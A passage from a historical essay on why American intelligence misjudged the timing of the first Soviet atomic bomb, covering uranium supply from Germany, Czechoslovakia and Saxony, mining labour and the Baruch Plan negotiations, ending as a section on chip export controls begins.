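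The calcium orders also held a clue about timing. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent Bitterfeld a list of purity limits based only on each element's theoretical neutron absorption. In February 1947 they replaced it with more realistic limits. The F-1 reactor had started up in Moscow between the two, on 25 December 1946, and Lowenhaupt later concluded that this was why the specifications changed. At the time he and his colleagues attributed the change to an experiment with a much smaller pile that could not sustain a reaction. Their guesses about Soviet progress lagged about six months behind events.

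### Heavy water as a second chokepoint

By July 1949 the analysts had definite proof that the Soviet Union had begun a large programme to produce heavy water, one of the two practical moderators for a plutonium reactor. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in his cover note to the joint committee's estimate that if the Soviet Union intended to use only heavy-water reactors, it could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951, and that the stockpile of heavy water was "the absolutely limiting factor".

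The other moderator was graphite. Arneson wrote that there were not even low-grade rumours of the Soviet Union making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor, but that a graphite reactor could not be dismissed. By then F-1, which used graphite, had been running for two and a half years. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The United States had chosen it in 1942 for much the same reason. The analysts based most of their forecast on American experience, but here they gave more weight to the absence of rumours.

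Lowenhaupt thought the calcium should have pointed the analysts to graphite. Graphite reactors need purer uranium than heavy-water reactors, and the Bitterfeld specifications were strict enough for graphite. The analysts drew no conclusion from this because the United States used the same very pure uranium in both types, and they assumed that the Soviet Union might too. The specifications did show that Soviet planners were keeping graphite open as an option, though they didn't prove that the reactor used it. The Soviet Union did not run a heavy-water reactor, even for research, until 1951.

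Arneson also reported that a chemical plant, which appeared to be for extracting plutonium, seemed to be complete, and this pointed to an early date. He cautioned that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had anything to extract, as the United States had done during the war. The actual Soviet plant had opened the previous December, and the reactor was already running.

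His note also gives the ore figures behind the estimate. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had most probably accumulated 1,325 tons of uranium oxide, and at most 2,150, and was adding 570 to 850 tons a year. They expected it to exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year and the Czechoslovak mines between 1955 and 1957. They expected all the mines then in use to be empty by 1957, after providing enough ore for about 2,500 tons of metal in total.

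This calculation covered only the mines already working, so it assumed that the Soviet Union would open no new ones in eight years. It was also wrong about some of the existing mines, since mining in Saxony continued until 1990. Even so, the lower figure for the accumulated stock came to about 1,120 tons of uranium, more than seven times what the production reactor held. By the analysts' own figures, a shortage of uranium was no longer preventing the Soviet Union from building its first bomb.

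### Export controls before CoCom

The analysts also expected a shortage of equipment to slow the Soviet project. Western governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which they agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, only in late 1949, so Steury cannot be right that its comprehensive restrictions on equipment for uranium production began after April 1946. The date probably comes from Lowenhaupt, whose memoirs Steury relied on heavily. Lowenhaupt recalled that the United States put vacuum pumps on "the 'COCOM' export control list" in April 1946, apparently using a later name for an American list.

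The early controls were therefore American measures, and they were narrower than the later system. Listing the pumps blocked an order that Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York, had recently placed. In 1947, the military command in the American zone of Germany learned that Bitterfeld needed pumps from a firm in that zone, and then stopped all shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone.

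Other goods got through the controls. Lowenhaupt says American intelligence later identified about three million dollars' worth of purchases by one group at Amtorg, active between late 1946 and mid-1948, as apparently meant for the Soviet atomic programme. They included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore wastes. He doubted that the controls had slowed the Soviet project much, if at all, but was sure they had made Soviet-bloc industry quickly start making a wider range of goods.

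The forecasters were more confident than this. According to Steury, a March 1948 report relied heavily on the assumption that the controls were working, and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief in Soviet commercial isolation probably explains why forecasters in 1947 and 1948 pushed the expected date of a Soviet bomb back to 1953.

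In 1948 American and British intelligence also prepared to have an agent at Bitterfeld contaminate the calcium with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. But the plant stopped distilling calcium for about a year, probably because the Soviet Union had opened its own distillation plant. The agent also lost his nerve.

### How much of the error came from uranium

On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" on the Soviet bomb. He meant estimates of the uranium supply inside the Soviet Union that rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Steury partly supports him, reporting that the analysts thought the lack of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviet Union had gained from German scientists or spying.

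If uranium had determined the forecast date, however, a higher estimate of Soviet uranium should have brought that date forward. In July 1948, the CIA told Truman that earlier figures for Soviet reserves had been too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build by 1955, but left the most probable date of the first one at mid-1953. That same month, the British Joint Intelligence Committee reasoned mainly from the limited supply of uranium and forecast a bomb by January 1951, two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable date. Forecasters who believed uranium was scarce could evidently arrive at very different dates.

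Another common explanation is that the analysts assumed the Soviet Union would do everything as the United States had. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls this mirror-imaging and blames it for Groves's forecast. It certainly affected the analysts' idea of scale, since they expected reactors as large as Hanford's, but the American example was a good guide to timing. The United States took two years and seven and a half months to get from its first reactor, started on 2 December 1942, to its first test on 16 July 1945. Adding that interval to 1 June 1947, when the analysts thought the Soviet Union had at best a pilot reactor running, gives mid-January 1950, which matches the lower limit in their report. Had they known that F-1 started on 25 December 1946, the same calculation would have given 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

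Such close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the method behind the earliest date was sound and the starting point was wrong. The analysts got the starting point wrong partly because they thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium metal for more than a pilot reactor. That mistake accounts for only months of the CIA's error, though. Most of it is the three years between mid-1950 and mid-1953.

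Doubts about Soviet industry probably account for some of those years. Houghton describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which Groves heard the heads of large American companies dismiss Soviet abilities. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, which had built Hanford, said the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. An executive of Union Carbide said it would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant to separate uranium-235 without knowledge from the United States. Carpenter's estimate was only a little too long, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not depend on a separation plant. Groves nevertheless became more pessimistic about Soviet industry, and in 1948 he told readers of a popular magazine that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if the United States had sent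 it complete blueprints in 1945.

The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the Manhattan Project. ORE denied until at least 1950 that this had helped. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. On that estimate, an analyst who got everything else right but left out the spying would have forecast a test between August 1950 and August 1951. Bethe, Seitz and the British committee all forecast dates within that period. The CIA's most probable date was another two to three years later, and no surviving evidence shows exactly how much of that further gap came from assumptions about uranium, industry or equipment.

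Poor organisation made all these mistakes harder to correct. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that the United States dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation, rebuilt it without urgency and scattered its analysts among several agencies. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and by Steury's count none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. But poor organisation does not explain how analysts treated the Bitterfeld evidence. Burr writes that ORE failed to consider it, but the June 1947 report shows that the analysts tracking the calcium compared it with the ore figures and chose to trust those figures.

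## Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The American analysts were right that the Soviet Union was short of uranium when the war ended. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow had access to seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945. Soviet metallurgists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only the previous autumn. The first two reactors would need 196 tonnes of uranium between them.

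The Soviet Union was short of uranium largely because it had done little searching. Mellor (2021) explains in *Soviet uranium boosters* that uranium had mattered before the war mainly as a source of small amounts of radium. Tiuia-Muiun, a mine in present-day Kyrgyzstan, yielded 5,000 tonnes of ore between 1923 and 1936, then closed when the miners hit groundwater. The deposit at Taboshar, in present-day Tajikistan, also had low-grade ore. Officials would not pay for more mining until scientists found a practical use for uranium, and the scientists needed more uranium to look for one. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tonnes.

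Stalin's government began work on an atomic bomb in the autumn of 1942 but was slow to obtain uranium. In August 1943 it told officials to plan for at least 100 tonnes in 1944. By December the plan was for 10 tonnes of uranium salts, and Kurchatov complained that this put off his graphite reactor indefinitely. His letter appears in *Уран для мира* ("Uranium for the World", 2014), a history of the Soviet mines in Saxony by Висмутяне, an association of people who worked there. In December 1944 the government handed uranium mining to the NKVD, the secret police, which also ran the labour camps. Soviet mines produced 14.6 tonnes in 1945.

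### The German stocks

In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, proposed sending teams to search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had developed it. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, when Kurchatov's whole laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. A group in Vienna found nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. Much more uranium was at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where Auergesellschaft had its uranium factory. Groves had asked for an air raid on the factory to keep it out of Soviet hands, and on 15 March, 612 American bombers dropped almost 1,700 tonnes of bombs on it. The Soviet searchers still found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide there.

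The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin found a similar amount in Germany. Records at a Berlin factory showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not where it had gone. At their request, Soviet counter-intelligence arrested the head of the company's Belgian office, who named Neustadt under interrogation. Germany has about twenty towns called Neustadt, and ten were then in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin tried nine before they reached Neustadt-Glewe, where a tannery was storing the uranium in barrels. They sent more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide to Moscow.

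The Americans had got to a larger stock first. A warehouse at Stassfurt held about 1,200 tonnes of sodium uranate, a uranium compound, which the Germans had taken from Belgium and of which they later sent back 150 to 200 tonnes. In April 1945 an American team removed nearly all the rest in less than a week, although Stassfurt lay in the zone that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union. The removal denied the Soviet Union perhaps 1,000 tonnes, several times what its own teams found. *Висмутяне* describes the Neustadt barrels as part of the Stassfurt cargo that got stuck on the way west.

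Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. According to a report to Stalin that January, all the material taken from Germany and Czechoslovakia contained 220 tonnes of uranium. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved the project a year.

Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo, the Combined Development Trust's main source of ore. The Trust's control of the mine's later output did not extend to ore already sold. Groves's figure of 97 percent of world output also did not include these stocks.

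### Jáchymov and Saxony

By the end of 1943 Groves controlled the uranium of the Belgian Congo and Canada, but Germany held Jáchymov, in the mountains between Czechoslovakia and Saxony. The Red Army occupied the mines there in August 1945. Soviet inspectors found about 16 tonnes of stored rich ore and concentrates, containing about 6 tonnes of uranium, and thought the mines could produce 20 to 30 tonnes of uranium a year. By mid-October Czechoslovakia had handed over material containing 24.7 tonnes of uranium.

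A secret treaty of 23 November 1945 made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet officials may have modelled the treaty on the agreement the United States and Britain had made with Belgium a year earlier. In September 1947 a local Communist official complained that the mines had met only 60 percent of the previous month's plan.

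Soviet geologists found uranium just across the border in Saxony, which had looked less promising. Miners had worked its silver deposits for centuries, and German geologists knew that the veins held some uranium. In October 1945 one of them, Professor Schumacher of the mining academy at Freiberg, advised the Soviet authorities that the uranium at Schneeberg could interest only mineralogists and that measuring radiation there was pointless. The Soviet geologists still carried gamma-ray counters through more than 8 kilometres of old tunnels, and detected uranium that the silver miners had left behind.

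In the summer of 1945, the geologists' first estimate for the Saxon side of the mountains was 150 tonnes of uranium. In 1946 a government commission estimated that two of the deposits held 300 tonnes, but noted that it had only partly assessed them. Exploration of four deposits that summer raised their estimated total to 1,500 tonnes, and in August and September geologists also found rich new veins at Oberschlema.

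The mines in Saxony delivered 15.7 tonnes of uranium in 1946, more than the 11 tonnes planned. In May 1947 the Soviet government reorganised them as a company called Wismut and took their uranium as war reparations. By the end of 1950 they had delivered 2,479 tonnes. In July 1949 American analysts had forecast only slightly more, 2,500 tonnes, for all the mines then supplying the Soviet Union, and had expected Saxony's uranium to run out in about a year.

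Wismut later expanded into neighbouring Thuringia and kept mining until 1990. *Висмутяне* gives its lifetime output as 231,000 tonnes, and Bukharin (1996), in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia*, estimates about 220,000. By the end of 1950, Wismut had mined only about 1 percent of the higher figure.

The American forecast was bad, but the Soviet estimate of 1,500 tonnes was also less than 1 percent of Wismut's eventual output, even though the people who made it had access to the mines. Both figures covered only the uranium geologists had found by then. Such estimates grow as long as somebody pays for more searching, so they can't show when a country will run out.

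### Central Asia and poor ore

Inside the Soviet Union, the ore contained between 0.01 and 0.12 percent uranium and lay mostly in remote mountains. The amount of ore that a programme has to mine is

M = U / (g × r),

where U is the uranium it needs, g is the grade of the ore, and r is the share of the uranium that processing recovers. Suppose that r is 80 percent and the programme needs 150 tonnes for a production reactor. At 3 percent uranium, a grade that miners in Saxony could reach by picking out the best pieces, it needs 6,250 tonnes of ore. At 0.12 percent it needs about 156,000 tonnes, and at 0.01 percent nearly 1.9 million.

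A mill removes most of that weight in stages. Workers first pick out the richest pieces, by eye or with a radiation counter, and machines crush and grind the rest. Pitchblende, the most important uranium mineral, is much heavier than ordinary rock, so water can carry off the lighter grains and leave a richer mixture. When the uranium is too finely scattered for this, the mill dissolves it with acid or alkali, then adds another chemical to make it settle out as a solid. Soviet industry could do all of this, but low-grade ore took more miners, mills, chemicals and transport for every tonne of uranium.

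During 1945 the Soviet government increased the number of people mining uranium and building the mines and mills from 300 to 10,000. Combine No. 6, the uranium enterprise in Central Asia, had seven mines and five mills. By mid-1946, 320 geological parties were looking for uranium across the country. Anyone who led the discovery of a deposit with at least 1,000 tonnes of uranium, at a grade of 1 percent or more, could expect a furnished house, a car, double pay and free travel for life. Soviet mines produced 1,072 tonnes between 1946 and 1950, an annual average almost fifteen times their output in 1945.

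Bulgaria also agreed in October 1945 to mine its uranium through a joint company with the Soviet Union, which sent more than 300 specialists. Bukharin estimates that Bulgaria eventually produced about 25,000 tonnes, the Czech lands about 100,000 and the Soviet Union itself about 295,000. Gordin notes that people had thought uranium was rare because so few had looked for it.

The United States was making a similar change. In December 1949 Carroll Wilson, general manager of its Atomic Energy Commission, announced that new processes had made the low-grade ores of the Colorado plateau usable. The cost of processing them had kept the country dependent on the Congo and Canada, but Wilson said it could now go on making bombs with American ore alone, according to the Otago Daily Times' *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (1949). So within about four years of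 Groves's letter on the world's uranium, both countries were mining ore that had once been too expensive to use.

### Who did the mining

Miners bore much of the cost that Groves had thought prohibitive. In Central Asia, the NKVD put camp prisoners to work in uranium mines and mills that had previously employed ordinary workers.

In Saxony the Soviet authorities conscripted workers under a compulsory labour order issued in January 1946 by the Allied Control Council, the four-power body governing Germany. That April the labour office in Aue had to find 800 men for the mines. Thousands of people reported for work, collected their ration cards and disappeared within days. The mines also offered better food and, from late 1947, higher wages, with underground workers earning 40 percent more than they would in other mines. Prisoners of war with useful skills could go home at once if they agreed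 to work there. By 1950 Wismut had about 198,000 German workers.

Many of the workers had never been in a mine before. The old silver workings were narrow, and at first people climbed in and out by ladder. The mines relied on natural draughts for air, and this poor ventilation exposed the miners to more radon, a radioactive gas from uranium ore that causes lung cancer. In places one foreman supervised more than 200 miners. Wismut veterans, who generally remember the company with pride, acknowledge that there were many accidents. In April 1947 the Saxon trade unions asked for work clothing, leave to visit families and a say in safety. They also asked that managers punish workers only with fines, and only for offences at work. The next month, the Soviet commander in Germany ordered that conditions be improved.

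The expulsion of Czechoslovakia's German population left the Jáchymov mines short of labour, so the Soviet Union sent German prisoners of war, who made up 3,563 of the 7,966 employees in 1948. The first 209 convicts arrived in March 1949. By January 1950 there were 3,980, and Zeman counts 41.6 percent of them as political prisoners. The convicts came too late to affect the first Soviet bomb, since the reactor that made its plutonium had started in June 1948.

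### How much time the shortage cost

The uranium shortage was still real. Gordin lists it among the things that most slowed the Soviet project, along with ruined industry and the needs of civilians. Mellor writes that it held up the bomb in the first years after the war, "but not for long".

| Uranium needed or obtained | Tonnes of uranium |
|---|---|
| Needed for F-1 | 46 |
| Needed for the first load of the production reactor | 150 |
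| In hand, May 1945 | about 6 |
| From Soviet mines, 1945 | 14.6 |
| Taken from Germany and Czechoslovakia, 1945 | 220 |
| From Saxon mines, 1946 | 15.7 |
| From Soviet mines, 1946 to 1950 | 1,072 |
| From Saxon mines, 1946 to 1950 | 2,479 |

The 220 tonnes of uranium that the Soviet Union brought from Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1945 were 24 tonnes more than its first two reactors needed. Yet *Висмутяне* reports that the project could not accumulate the 150 tonnes for the production reactor until the beginning of 1948. This was probably because the uranium was in oxides and other compounds, which plants still had to purify and turn into metal, losing some in the process. The American project had met the same difficulty in 1942, when it could get ore but hardly any metal.

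Kurchatov's claim that the German uranium saved a year seems reasonable. Without it, the project would have had about 60 tonnes by the end of 1946, plus whatever Soviet mines produced that year. That would have been enough for F-1 but probably less than half of what the two reactors needed together. The rest would have had to come from mines that were only beginning to produce large amounts. The largest mining district in Saxony, Johanngeorgenstadt, yielded 7.6 tonnes in 1946 and 57 in 1947. At that rate of growth, the missing uranium would have arrived in 1948, but too late for the second reactor to start that June.

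It is harder to say how long the remaining shortage delayed the bomb. The Soviet project got from its first reactor to its first test almost exactly as fast as the American project, which had plenty of ore. So if the shortage caused a long delay, most of it probably came before the first Soviet reactor, F-1, started in December 1946. Kurchatov was certainly waiting for uranium in 1943 and 1944. But he was also running a small laboratory in the middle of a war, and the bomb became an urgent national project only after Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union already had most of the German uranium.

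The uranium shortage may have caused some delay in the later stage that is hard to detect, because a project with stolen American information might otherwise have gone faster than the American one. Burr's estimate that espionage saved a year or two suggests how much time the project could have lost to other handicaps, including the uranium shortage, without falling behind the American pace. A delay of several months to about a year fits this evidence best. It could have been longer, but the shortage can hardly account for the almost four years between the actual test and the CIA's most probable date.

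Scarcity limited the size of the Soviet programme for much longer. Bukharin thinks it was a major constraint until large new mining centres opened in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Russia in the 1960s and early 1970s. By 1969 the Soviet Union had 13 reactors making plutonium. He estimates that the plutonium programme used about 410,000 tonnes of natural uranium over the reactors' lifetimes, about 2,000 times what the first two reactors needed to start.

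## The expected length of the atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In 1946, while Soviet geologists were still surveying the old silver mines of Saxony, the United States proposed handing all the world's uranium to an international authority. Talks on the proposal took place during the atomic monopoly, the period from July 1945 to August 1949 when only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials did not know how long the monopoly would last, and their guesses affected how much they would give up for an agreement.

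The United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control in November 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate it. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out American policy. Groves was a member, as were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen American wartime research. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a government power agency.

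### An authority that would own the uranium

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would do all the mining, keep the stockpiles, and run the large reactors and separation plants. Countries could still run small research reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

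The consultants rejected a simpler scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material share many steps, so the inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with a legal plant. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

Like Groves's purchases, this plan depended on uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium could yield bomb material only with a fairly large amount of uranium. The consultants thought controls on these two metals had a reasonable prospect of working "for the next decade or two". They expected prospectors to find many new deposits, but believed that rich ore formed only in special geological conditions, so the Authority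 would have relatively few areas to survey.

By August 1946 Groves had told the American negotiators that uranium's military value would create great pressure to mine low-grade deposits, and that someone might one day extract uranium from seawater, according to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946).

Poor ore is a bigger problem for a government trying to buy up the world's supply than for an authority that can send surveyors anywhere, because mining enough of it to load a reactor is a huge operation that is hard to hide from visitors. But the plan could not work without access, and the Soviet Union admitted almost no foreigners except diplomats and Communists.

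The consultants envisioned a gradual transfer of control, first of raw materials, then of the production plants, and finally of explosives. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee left it to the United States to decide later when to stop making bombs.

Merely explaining the plan to other governments would reveal some secrets. The committee thought these secrets might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons within five years. But it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, and it thought the secrets would make little difference to a slower programme. This confidence in a long monopoly was an argument for telling the Soviet Union more. Bush and Conant signed this letter, although in 1945 they had estimated that the Soviet Union needed only three to four years.

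### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the United Nations commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority and called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan".

Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment for violations. The consultants had left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He also proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council lose their usual veto over punishments for atomic violations.

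Baruch justified this by arguing that there might be little time to respond. He thought another country might need several years to produce a bomb from nothing. But once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might produce a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

He also made the order of the stages more explicit. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. But surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it would be among the Authority's first tasks. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its territory and give up its uranium while the United States still had its bombs.

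Even then, the Americans had not firmly promised to destroy their bombs. At the August meeting, Admiral Turner pointed out that Baruch had said only that the treaty would settle how to dispose of them. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations.

Groves told the same meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. On that schedule, an agreement signed that day would have left the United States with bombs until at least August 1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb two years before that, so Stalin could end the American monopoly sooner by building a bomb than by signing the treaty. An American who expected the Soviet project to take 15 or 20 years could sincerely consider five years a generous offer.

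### Why the expected length matters

A simple model shows how a forecast can affect a government's terms. Suppose a government looks ahead H years and expects its monopoly to last for the first T of them. Each year of monopoly is worth v to it, and each later year, when its rival is also armed, costs it c. Without an agreement it expects

vT − c(H − T).

Suppose an agreement would end both the monopoly and the arms race at once, which the model counts as zero. The government may have to pay a price p for it, for example by accepting weaker inspection. It gains from signing if

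p ≤ c(H − T) − vT = cH − (c + v)T.

Each extra year of expected monopoly therefore reduces by c + v the most that the government will give up for an agreement. If v and c are both 1 and the government looks 30 years ahead, it will give up as much as 22 when it expects a 4-year monopoly. When it expects a 20-year monopoly, the limit is −10, so the rival would have to compensate it for signing.

The forecast matters less to a government that looks further ahead. Over 200 years the same two limits are 192 and 160, so the government would give up a lot in either case. Secretary of War Henry Stimson reasoned in roughly this way in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). He wrote that it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was then a willing partner. He wanted the United States to approach the Soviet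 Union directly, with British backing, and offer to stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make the Soviet Union work harder on its own bomb.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting. A government that expects a long monopoly can let one round of talks fail and try again later.

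### What officials expected and what they advised

| Adviser or negotiator | Expected time to a Soviet bomb | Terms favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 1945 | 3 to 4 years | Free exchange of information within an international control organisation |
| Stimson, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | A direct offer to stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did too |
| Groves, 1945 | up to 20 years | Continued bomb production until a workable international policy existed |
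| Joint Chiefs of Staff, January 1946 | 5 to 7 years with foreign equipment, 15 to 20 without | International control, but no hurry and no destruction of American bombs |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, April 1946 | no more than 5 years | Control by stages, with safeguards before any release of secrets |
| Baruch, June 1946 | several years | Control by stages, and punishment without a veto |

Bush and Conant gave the shortest forecast and favoured some of the most open terms, while Groves gave one of the longest and wanted to keep making bombs. The model predicts this pattern, but the other cases fit it less well. In *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, Patterson used the same range as Stimson, whom he was about to succeed. He told Truman that the monopoly would almost certainly end within twenty years, the long end of that range, and that this should guide American policy towards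 an agreement.

In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planners, who had consulted Groves, estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need about ten years longer if it could not get specialised machinery and help from the countries best able to provide them. Uranium played little part in this estimate because they thought all the major powers had some access to it. They described the bomb's secret as mainly industrial know-how, including "top notch" American management.

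The Joint Chiefs wanted the United States to lead the negotiations before other countries had bombs, because its advantage would fade. They also advised that "progress should not be hurried". The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if a Soviet bomb was fifteen years away than if it was three.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, quotes a record of a meeting at which Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. According to the record, Conant had learned nothing about it on a visit to Russia, "and the assumption is that they know nothing". Conant's visit was weak evidence, because Russia hid its work from visitors. Admiral Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, advised Baruch that the bomb should be an advantage in negotiating peace treaties with the defeated countries. He wanted no treaty limits on American production until those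 treaties were ratified and tests had shown that the inspection system worked.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the American order. He wanted a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and governments would consider how to enforce it only afterwards. Countries would have to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American government chronology in an archive hosted by ICAAD. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. Under his plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check on the Soviet Union.

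In August John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, told the American military representatives that the delegation did not intend to compromise on basic principles. Another associate, Ferdinand Eberstadt, did not even want to consider an alternative plan. Groves wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had been given every chance, so that the United States would have support for whatever it did after a refusal.

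The Soviet position changed somewhat that autumn, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Beria that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 29 October Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But on 7 November he proposed adding permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would still have its veto, and Stalin agreed two days later.

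On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued into 1948 but achieved nothing. Five days before the vote, Kurchatov's team had started the first Soviet reactor.

### Whether confidence in the monopoly prevented an agreement

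Historians such as Gregg Herken and Larry Gerber connect the rigid American terms with confidence in the monopoly. Wu similarly argues that mistaken forecasts seem to have encouraged the United States to think it could get international control on its own terms. She acknowledges that the forecasts' influence is hard to measure and infers it partly from how the talks went.

Byrnes's remarks to Baruch, Leahy's advice and the Joint Chiefs' paper support this view by showing that people around the negotiations thought the United States had time or leverage. But none records an American refusing a particular concession because a Soviet bomb was many years away.

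Vandenberg's position is the best evidence for a different explanation, that Congress and distrust determined the American terms. He was the leading Republican on foreign policy, and a treaty would have needed the Senate's consent. Gordin reports that in December 1945 Vandenberg thought the Soviet Union might work out the science in two years. In April 1946 he expected the American secret to last no more than five years. He still insisted on stages, and Baruch told the August meeting that Vandenberg and another senator, Tom Connally, had been "most emphatic" about them. News in early 1946 of Soviet atomic spying in Canada had also made Americans more suspicious.

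The United States was also rapidly sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army. By January 1947, according to a historian Wu cites, giving up the bomb would have left the United States "naked". The United States therefore had a reason to keep the bomb even if its monopoly would be short, although people who expected the monopoly to last could more easily rely on the bomb in place of troops.

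Other evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused any plan with effective outside control. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection is late, but it fits what Sobolev said at the time and the resources the Soviet government was putting into uranium.

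Stalin also had reason to doubt American intentions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that he learned something of the secret effort to buy up the world's uranium from Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington. When Baruch offered to put uranium under international ownership, Stalin already knew that the United States and Britain were trying to keep it from him.

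Confidence in the monopoly probably made the American negotiators more comfortable with a long transition and less interested in alternatives. But the Senate would probably have demanded a staged transition anyway, and better terms might not have persuaded Stalin to accept foreign control of his mines and reactors. The direct offer Stimson proposed might have tested Stalin's willingness to cooperate, but the United States never made it. Stimson thought the Soviet Union would be less receptive after a series of threats, or if the offer came through an international conference.

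### Military planning up to 1949

The same confidence affected what the armed forces prepared for. Wu writes that the United States tried to use the bomb in place of large numbers of troops, which becomes much riskier once the other side has bombs too. In January 1946 the Joint Chiefs had said that without effective controls the country would need forward bases, instant air defence, forces that could mobilise very quickly, and plans to keep production going after an atomic attack. Planners could put off paying for these longer if they expected the Soviet bomb to come later.

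The armed services disagreed about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and Gordin notes that their forecasts matched their interests. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early. The Navy expected one later, perhaps because it feared that atomic weapons would make the Navy obsolete.

The United States was also short of uranium. According to Department of State records, the new secretary of state, George Marshall, told colleagues in 1947 that the country lacked enough raw material for its atomic programme. Someone had suggested making aid to other countries depend on their supplying it. George Kennan, one of Marshall's advisers, objected that the United States would face severe criticism if people learned it was trading relief for uranium.

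## What the chip controls forbid and what was expected of them

The United States tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union mainly by buying it first. To restrict chips, it relies on export licences, which officials can refuse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and can apply them to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This matters because factories in Asia make most of the world's advanced chips.

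### From one company to a whole country

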